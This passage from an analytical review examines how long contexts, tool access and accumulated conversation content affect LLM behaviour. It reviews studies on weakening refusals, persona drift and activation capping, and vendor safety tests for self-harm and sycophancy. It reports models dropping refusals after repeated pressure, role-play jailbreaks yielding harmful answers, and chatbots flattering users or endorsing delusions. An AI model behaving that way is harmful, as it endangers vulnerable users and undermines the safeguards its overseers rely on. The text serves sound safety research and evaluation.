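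They also tried compacting the history into a summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, Opus scored 70.2% with compaction and 70.0% with its full history, while Sol scored 82.4% with compaction and 84.4% with its full history. On 89 command-line tasks, compaction raised Opus's score by 4.6 points and lowered Sol's by 3.3 points, a loss of three tasks. So the history did these agents little harm, unless the summaries lost enough useful information to roughly offset the benefit of removing clutter.

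But on these two benchmarks, the median full-history run peaked at between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, so the comparison shows little about what happens at 200,000.

Belcak and colleagues also tested tasks with very long documents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher when it searched the documents with software tools than when it received all the text at once. Some of this gain may come from the tools' ability to search and count exactly. Opus gained up to 40 points, but some of the documents were longer than its 200,000-token window.

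Shortening the history had the opposite effect in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), where it made success decline faster as tasks grew longer. Nine mostly older models carried out sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. Each doubling in the number of operations lowered the log odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. When a single message contained all the operations, the drop was 0.40, statistically indistinguishable from the drop with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline.

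The single-message result is good evidence that splitting the work into turns was not the main cause of the decline. The shortened histories are weaker evidence about length, because shortening them also removed the models' earlier work. Belcak's agents may have lost so little because they wrote their own summaries of what they needed.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after their first error, so some of this apparent rise in hazard may come from earlier errors carried forward.

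### Refusals in long contexts

A longer context can make a model refuse more often or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens after the task, the refusal rate of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, began at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The abstract gives its final rate as about 10%, but the results section says that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5 refused often at every length.

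A change in refusals is hard to interpret if the agent is also losing its ability to complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. A Grok agent that no longer refuses a harmful request at 200,000 tokens probably can't carry it out either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying. It stayed fairly capable, and its scores on harmful tasks rose with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

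The type of padding also mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, lower with relevant Wikipedia articles and random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. All four types add length, but only the task descriptions give the agent other instructions that it might follow. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to the agent's first action.

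If distance from the request weakens refusals, repeating the request should restore them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested this on models that accept images as well as text. The agents refused less often as tool outputs accumulated. In one example, Qwen3-VL explained how to disable a door lock after five tool calls, though it refused the same request without tools. Repeating the original request and image reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. This reduction supports the distance explanation, but its small size suggests that most of the failures had other causes.

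Access to tools may itself weaken a model's refusals. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched requests with and without tools. For 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the refusal did not carry over to tool use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. An experimenter who compares a short chat with a long agent run could easily mistake this change for an effect of length, so she has to give the agent the same tools at every length.

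Agents can also abandon a refusal later in the same run. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), an agent that had refused a dangerous request later completed it in 8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The agents were under continued pressure, so these figures don't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of repeated attempts to change the agent's mind.

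### Continuing another model's conversation

Companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for instance when one service is overloaded. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used such switches to vary the content of a history while keeping the number of turns fixed. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. They compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply. They tested each of the 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations per benchmark.

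In one benchmark, the user asked ten questions about a passage that stayed in the context. DeepSeek-V3.2's last answer scored 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when GPT-5 nano had written the earlier answers. GPT-5 nano's own last answer scored 4.2 points higher when it followed Gemini 3 Flash. The change was statistically significant for 16 of the 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. Sinha and colleagues found the same tendency to follow the history when the earlier errors were the model's own.

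The other benchmark had only three turns, each adding requirements such as a word limit or a format. Differences were larger here, from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. But Khraishi and colleagues say the score partly reflects how well the first model met the early requirements, so a weak model could gain from a strong predecessor without writing a better final reply. The passage questions are clearer evidence because only the last answer is scored.

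These differences can't come from the number of turns, and they go in both directions. The histories may have differed somewhat in length, since some models write longer replies, but the conversations were far too short to cause the damage that Du and colleagues found at 30,000 tokens.

### Changes of opinion

Accumulated text can also change a model's stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In some tasks, two models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%.

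In other tasks, models read long political texts with no attempt at persuasion, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Their answers tended to move towards the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive. Length alone can't explain why long texts shift a model's answers in opposite directions. Testing a neutral text of the same length would show how many answers change after any long reading.

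More text sometimes produced a larger change. Geng and colleagues let models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. The shift generally grew with the amount read when the books were conservative, but usually appeared early or not at all when they were progressive. A longer extract contains more of the author's argument as well as more tokens, so even the growing shift could come from content.

In a further test, the researchers selected the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok changed its position in 90% of cases after reading complete conservative texts, and still did so when the researchers blanked out the 200 closest sentences. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its passages on the topic. But the ten closest sentences on their own changed Grok's position in 77% of cases. With three texts and ten questions, the difference between 77% and 90%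 is only four cases out of 30. Ten sentences therefore produced most of the effect without a long context.

During persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept changing up to the tenth round. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore suggest that a model has stabilised while its behaviour is still changing.

### A gradual rise or a change of state?

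An effect of length alone fits a turn-dependent hazard. If every conversation grows by about 300 tokens per turn, all of them reach 30,000 tokens at turn 100, and length raises the risk equally in each. A modest rise in risk has a limited effect. If length gradually doubled the 0.05% first-turn hazard from the earlier two-state example over 100 turns, 7.2% of conversations would fail instead of 4.9%. With the degraded state included, 56.5% failed in that example.

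The rise need not be gradual, though. Grok 4 Fast's scores dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Agent runs also grow at very different rates, depending on how much text their tools return. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's median run with a full history peaked at 18,000 tokens and its longest at 173,000. Token count is therefore probably a better measure of this risk for agents than step number.

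Content acts more like a change of state: at the same turn, a model can do better or worse depending on who wrote the earlier answers or which side of an argument it has read. The change can come early and may be reversible. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit at turn 2 as the user added conflicting requests about style. It complied again at turn 4, when the user restated the original limits. The instructions were only a few turns back, so a long context can't have caused the failure.

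For current models, the evidence that content matters is stronger than the evidence for length alone. Du and colleagues' cleanest results come from small models released by 2024, and performance fell much less in the larger models they tested. The newer long-document tests show substantial losses, but they add competing material as well as length. Padding a 2026 model's prompt with blank text to the lengths where these losses appear would show how much of the loss is due to length.

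## Do models drift out of their trained character?

Text that changes a model's opinions may also change the character it answers as. Developers train chatbots to reply as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but an LLM can produce many other characters because it first learned to continue text by all kinds of speakers. Persona drift happens when the model moves away from the trained assistant character during a conversation. If the new character is more willing to give harmful answers, the conversation has entered a degraded state.

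### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of an LLM produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so they can measure how far apart two replies are.

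The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations from the rest. This gave each role one point in the space, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part. They found the default assistant's point in the same way, by asking the questions without a role.

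They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

average activations of the default assistant − average activations of all fully played roles

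A reply's position is how far its average activations lie along this direction, with higher values closer to the assistant.

The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the assistant while it was writing, the model was more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally said it was Qwen. With the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical prose.

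### Which conversations cause drift?

To see how position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other LLMs play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems people take to a therapist, and philosophical questions about AI. The models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in the therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever of three LLMs played the user.

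Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations and least in writing. Gemma drifted somewhat even in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Messages that asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept models close to their assistant character. Messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience moved them away from it.

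These conversations can't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. The simulated users were told that their purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior", so they may have pushed harder than real people would. The three models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none used extended reasoning.

### The latest message or the whole history?

A drop in position over 15 turns could have two causes. The user's messages may become more emotional, with each reply matching only the latest message. Or the model may move a little further from the assistant character each turn and start the next turn from there. Only in the second case does the model's earlier drift affect its later drift.

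Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 messages into numbers that represent their meaning, then used a regression to test how well the latest user message predicts the next reply's position. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, depending on the model, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest message "rather than where it was before".

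That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The regression did not include the previous position, so we can't tell from it how much including that position would have improved the prediction. The user's messages also respond to the model's earlier replies, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a user writes "You're still hedging", that suggests the model hedged in its last reply, so the latest message can predict position partly because it contains information about the history.

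The 10% figure doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that position has no memory at all, so that each reply's position is a value fixed by the latest message plus random noise. Let R be the share of the variance in position that the message explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the values for consecutive messages. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in the *change* of position:

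R(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − Rρ))

If R is 0.65 and ρ is 0.55, which is plausible for a conversation that stays on one subject, the share is 10%. The latest message predicts the change poorly because the change also depends on the message before it. But a model that moved away from the assistant by a small, steady amount each turn, whatever the user wrote, would also produce a low figure. The result does count against a third possibility, that each message moves the model a predictable distance from its previous position, because the latest message would then predict the change well.

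Adding the previous position to the regression would be an easy next step. If it improved the predictions, though, that could be because the previous position contains information about the topic that isn't in the numbers for the latest message. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after different histories and compare the replies.

### Position and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues ran a test of this kind to find out whether distance from the assistant leads to harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They then used the same 440 harmful questions as second messages after each opening, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack, so only the opening could explain why some led to more harmful answers than others.

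The further a model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Models that stayed close to the assistant persona rarely gave harmful replies. When models were far from it, the rate depended on which character they played. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

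This is clear evidence that the hazard depends on the model's state, but an instruction to play a role produced that state. The instruction was still in the context when the harmful question was asked, and it may have influenced the answer directly. A model that drifts during a conversation about grief has no such instruction, so its risk at the same position could be higher or lower.

One of the paper's case studies also suggests that position doesn't capture everything that matters. In the first message, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant's normal range, but it then refused to help with a fake passport only about half the time. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful replies to only 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions,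 so the opening instruction was probably still affecting Qwen after its position had recovered.

### Activation capping

If drifting away from the assistant causes harm, limiting the drift should reduce it. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*, although it actually sets a minimum. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. Whenever the position ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the method replaces h with

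h + (τ − ⟨h, v⟩) v

This raises the position to τ if it is below τ, and leaves every other direction unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded answers, which was close to the assistant's average. The method worked best when they applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

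They tested it on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, jailbreaks of this kind succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the method may do slightly worse on new prompts.

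The evidence on gradual drift is thinner. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions, isolation or suicidal thoughts, and the capped model answered more responsibly. However, the replays reused the user's original messages, which were replies to the original model's answers, not the capped model's.

Lifting the cap partway through a replay would help answer the question about memory. If the model's position immediately fell to the level it had in the original conversation, the user's messages would be enough to explain the drift. If it fell only gradually, the model's own earlier replies must have contributed.

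### Assigned characters fade

Researchers first studied drift in characters assigned by a system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and had a program check whether the answer still followed the prompt. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within the eight rounds. Llama 2 also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's replies.

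Li and colleagues suggested *attention decay* as the cause. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly. They present this as a hypothesis, since something else could have reduced both the attention and the obedience.

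Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, extended the test to more than 100 rounds. They gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles of eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each cut. As the conversations went on, the characters faded and each model's personality scores moved towards its scores with no role. The number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a role from the model without one fell by 41% between the first round and the last.

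On average, models with a role also refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on, approaching the refusal rate of the model without a role. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat explained how to kill someone painfully when there was no earlier conversation, but refused after 102 rounds. Testing only the first turn would therefore have overestimated the risk in later turns.

Models drifted away from the assistant character in Lu's conversations but towards it here. Both results make sense if a model's character depends on its training and on all the text in its context. A role described once at the start has less influence as ordinary questions accumulate, so the model returns to the assistant character it was trained to have. A long conversation about loneliness or machine consciousness adds text that suits a different character, so the model drifts away from the assistant.

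The content of the conversation mattered as well as its length. After the same number of rounds, models had drifted further from their characters in conversations made up of everyday requests, such as recipes and travel plans, than in interviews about the characters' lives. The difference remained after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. Larger models kept to their characters better, but even the largest drifted.

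### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu's models hardly drifted in coding conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that coding agents' character changed in much longer sessions. They collected 57 real sessions, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At several points in a session, they copied the agent's context, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded it so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.

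When asked "What's your favorite programming language?" after filler, the model said it had no preferences, but after real coding work it chose Python. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In a session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler.

Only the content of the history differed, so the latest message can't be the only thing that matters. But the exact events and their order may matter little, because a shuffled session or an unrelated one had a similar effect.

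The drift was usually present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily. Compaction did not reliably remove it. Ding and colleagues report a context of about 30,000 characters, far less text than a session with thousands of agent steps would produce, so the copies probably contained only part of the session. If so, a late copy would have been no longer than an early one, which could help explain why the drift didn't grow steadily.

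These findings don't necessarily conflict with Lu's. Lu's users kept asking about code, and such requests may keep replies assistant-like even if the history has changed how the model would answer a personal question. The studies also measured different things, and a model can name a favourite language while its activations remain close to the assistant.

Naming a favourite language does no harm either. When the agents continued the same coding task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful information. In plain chat without tools, the same history led to longer replies that broke formatting instructions. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected kind of answer restored the assistant character in nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges suggest that much of this effect came from the interruption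 itself.

### Is drift bounded?

*Drift No More?* argues that drift fluctuates around a stable level rather than continuing to accumulate, and reports that reminders of the original goal can lower that level. In its tests, models either rewrote a passage under increasingly contradictory instructions or played customers of a shop or airline.

Drift here means the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

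D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree completely. To look for a stable level, the researchers related the change in D from one turn to the next to its current value:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b, which the researchers take as the stable level. For Llama 3.1 70B on the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the stable level was 14.8. The researchers interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back.

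But a value of b near −1 would appear without any such force. Adding D(t) to both sides gives

D(t + 1) = a + (1 + b)D(t) + noise

When b is −1, D(t) cancels and the next value doesn't depend on the current one, as with rolls of a die. After a six, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher, although nothing pulls the die back towards 3.5. In a large set of independent rolls, this regression would explain half the variance in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B it explained 49.4%.

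Taken at face value, the result suggests that divergence depends very little on its earlier values, which is a stronger claim than that it is bounded. The evidence is weak, though, because the rewriting task lasted eight turns and each fit appears to use only seven points, one for each change between turns. With so few points, even a quantity that wanders freely gives a negative b on average.

The effect of reminders was also less consistent than the paper claims. On the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7. With reminders, b for the 8B model was −2.44. If accurate, this would mean that any departure from the stable level changes direction and grows by 44% each turn, so the level would not be stable. Reminders helped most clearly in the customer conversations, where an LLM judge's scores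 for keeping to the customer's goal rose by 16% to 27%.

The paper's results don't contradict Lu's, because the two measures can change independently. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the tested model, so if an emotional conversation drew both models out of character in the same way, the divergence between them could stay level. A model could also stay fully in the assistant character and still have a high divergence because it words its answers differently from GPT-4.1. In the shop and airline conversations, the tested models were playing customers, so they weren't meant to keep to the assistant character.

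Even if persona drift does level off, the model may settle into a character that is more likely to give harmful answers.

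## Do chatbots' safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Microsoft and OpenAI have both said that their chatbots behave worse in long conversations, but neither gave failure rates at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more informative test results, but most of these don't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what people tend to say in long conversations.

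### What Microsoft and OpenAI said

Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot behaved erratically several times in its first week, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about that week, that in sessions "of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". It suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said the second problem takes a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't run into it.

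In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day. It also cleared the context after each session "so the model won't get confused". To justify the limits, it said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest the limits would inconvenience few people, but they don't show how often Bing misbehaved at turn 5 or at turn 15.

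Clearing the context reduces the risk only if the hazard rises during a session. Under a constant hazard, 50 turns carry the same risk in one session as they do split across ten. In the earlier two-state example, 28% of 50-turn conversations fail, but splitting those turns into ten fresh conversations lowers the chance of any failure to 7%.

OpenAI made a similar admission in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave no data, only the example that ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, then break its own rules "after many messages over a long period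 of time".

A model's training doesn't change during a conversation, but the growing context may make the model behave less safely. OpenAI's example would also fit a model whose chance of failure per reply stays constant. If every reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking the rules, the first reply will be acceptable 199 times out of 200, yet 63% of conversations with 200 replies will contain at least one bad reply.

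### OpenAI's tests

Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It had built a new set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing those most likely to make a model fail. On requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, it reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer and that its safety "holds up better over long conversations".

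The 95% is more reassuring if OpenAI counted conversations than if it counted replies. If 95% of replies were acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no bad ones, assuming that failures are independent. If 95% of conversations had no bad reply, and each had 20 replies, the failure rate would be about 0.26% per reply. Judgments of which replies are acceptable also vary. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

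In 2026 OpenAI began testing models in conversations that develop as the model answers. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, describes the method. A simulated user keeps trying to draw out a bad reply, and OpenAI reports the share of all the model's replies that comply with its policies. The older standard test checks only the final reply in a fixed dialogue. The table gives the self-harm results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

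| Model | Standard test: acceptable final replies | Simulated conversations: acceptable replies overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 93.4% | 90.1% |

The two tests use different cases and scoring, so the difference between the columns doesn't show the effect of a longer conversation. The difference also isn't stable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 Instant scored 87.8% on the standard test and 91.3% in the longer simulated conversations. By August its two scores were almost equal.

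An average over all replies can also hide failures that come late. Suppose a model gives nine acceptable replies in every conversation, then fails on the tenth half the time. It would score 95% on average, but only 50% if OpenAI graded just the last reply. OpenAI already checks every reply in these conversations, so it could use the same data to publish a failure rate for each turn.

Comparing two models within a column is safer. From the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard score barely moved, while the share of unacceptable replies in simulated conversations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls this increase statistically significant, and the standard test alone would not have revealed it. The simulated users' persistence could explain the increase just as well as the length of the conversations. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in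 undesirable replies about self-harm, and it plans to investigate why the results differ.

OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has improved resistance to jailbreaks, "including across longer trajectories", but the overview gives no figures for this.

### Continuing conversations that have already gone wrong

In December 2025, Anthropic published a post on how its Claude models handle suicide and self-harm. It took real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and had newer models continue them from the middle, so the earlier replies in these prefilled conversations came from another model. Anthropic also tested the same models on single messages and on multi-turn conversations it designed. The table gives the share of appropriate responses. The single-message scores are for requests that involved clear risk.

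| Model | Single message | Multi-turn conversation | Prefilled real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Single-message scores are poor predictors of scores on the other two tests. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single messages, but Sonnet responded inappropriately to 27% of the prefilled conversations and Opus to 9%. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the rate of inappropriate responses halved on single messages, from 2.8% to 1.4%, but fell by a factor of seven on prefilled conversations, from 64% to 9%.

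The drop from the first column to the second is harder to interpret, because the multi-turn test has a stricter standard for appropriate responses. It checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. Some multi-turn failures may therefore be clumsy responses rather than dangerous ones.

Anthropic attributes the difficulty of the prefilled test to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies that it reads as its own. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models doing arithmetic followed a pattern of past mistakes. But Anthropic's choice of conversations could produce low scores even if earlier replies had no influence. The conversations came from older Claude models, and Anthropic's description implies that it selected ones with inappropriate replies. If some came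 from Opus 4.1, that model was being tested on situations in which it had already failed. Users in the shared conversations may also have been in more difficult situations than the people in Anthropic's invented ones.

Opus 4.5's 91% is stronger evidence than Opus 4.1's 36%. Opus 4.5 usually recovered from conversations chosen to be hard, which shows that a bad history doesn't have to determine the next reply.

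Recovery from sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was far less common. Anthropic gave its models a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. If Opus 4.5 had the same 10% chance of correcting itself on each further turn, about a third of these conversations would still be uncorrected after ten turns.

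The same three models did well when they took part from the beginning. In an automated test, another Claude model acted out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges. All three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, both for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. A model that rarely starts flattering a user can therefore still be likely to continue once the flattery is in its context. An evaluator who tested only fresh conversations would miss this.

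The 10% figure probably exaggerates the problem, however, because Anthropic did not filter this set for inappropriate replies, and some conversations may have contained little to correct. Anthropic also attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which its testers sometimes found excessive. A model could score well on this test by contradicting every user, though that would make it unpleasant to use.

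Later results are hard to compare with these. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on multi-turn suicide and self-harm tests in December. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% for Mythos Preview, and attributes the improvement to updated graders. Much of the variation across the three models may therefore come from changes in grading rather than in safety.

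Anthropic ran the December tests without the system prompt that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. That prompt seems to matter a good deal. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed them. The next month, Anthropic reported that the system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The earlier evidence that characters assigned by a system prompt fade as a conversation grows is a good reason to measure whether this protection is as strong at turn 100 as at turn 10.

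### A small test with the length held fixed

In a pilot that Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, each simulated user talked with a chatbot for exactly 12 turns. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, judged how far the chatbot had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. The average score was 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73).

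The exact test gave a p-value of 0.0078 (4 in 512). With nine simulated users, that value is possible only if eight of them had lower scores with grounding, so the average does not depend on one or two extreme cases. But nine simulated users can't represent the range of people who hold delusional beliefs, and AI judges may not agree with clinicians about what counts as endorsement.

The judges may also have been able to guess which intervention a conversation had received. Although Liu and colleagues had removed the text of the interventions, a program identified the right group from the chatbot's replies 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. If grounding made the chatbot sound more clinical, for example, the judges could have rewarded the tone.

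A single safety instruction worked about as well as repeated grounding, with a difference of 0.03 points (interval −0.20 to 0.18). If the instruction's effect wore off within a few turns, repeated grounding should have worked clearly better. Each conversation received only one score, so the effect could still have started to fade near the end without being detected.

The pilot's conversations differed in content but not in length, so it gives some evidence that the content of the history affects how much a chatbot endorses false beliefs. It has no short conversations for comparison, so it can't show whether the same chatbot would have endorsed them less at turn 2 than at turn 12.

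### Long conversations or riskier users?

In real use, people decide when a conversation ends, and someone in a crisis may keep talking for much longer than someone who wants a recipe. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If these users account for a larger share of long conversations than of short ones, harmful replies will be more common in long conversations even if the model's behaviour doesn't change as a conversation goes on.

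Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful reply on 0.01% of turns with ordinary users and on 1% of turns with users in crisis, however long they have been talking. Users in crisis account for one in 1,000 short conversations and one in 20 long ones. The rate of harmful replies is then 0.011% per turn in short conversations and 0.06% in long ones, more than five times higher. In the earlier examples, differences in risk between conversations made the hazard fall because failure ended the risky ones. Here the risky conversations continue after a failure, so those differences can raise the average rate.

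A bad reply can also make a conversation longer. A user whose chatbot agrees that aircraft are sending him messages may keep talking to it for much longer than one whose chatbot gently disagrees. Counting failures by the conversation's final length would then make length look like a cause of the failure rather than a result. Counting failures by the turn on which they occur avoids this error.

Chat logs from people who developed delusions can show when a chatbot first agreed with a false belief and what the user wrote next. On their own, they can't show how often this happens, because they leave out users who lost interest or whose chatbots disagreed. Logs that cover several months can also include different versions of a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on a set of difficult conversations involving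 signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. Someone who talked to ChatGPT throughout that autumn would have seen its behaviour change for reasons unrelated to the length of the conversation.

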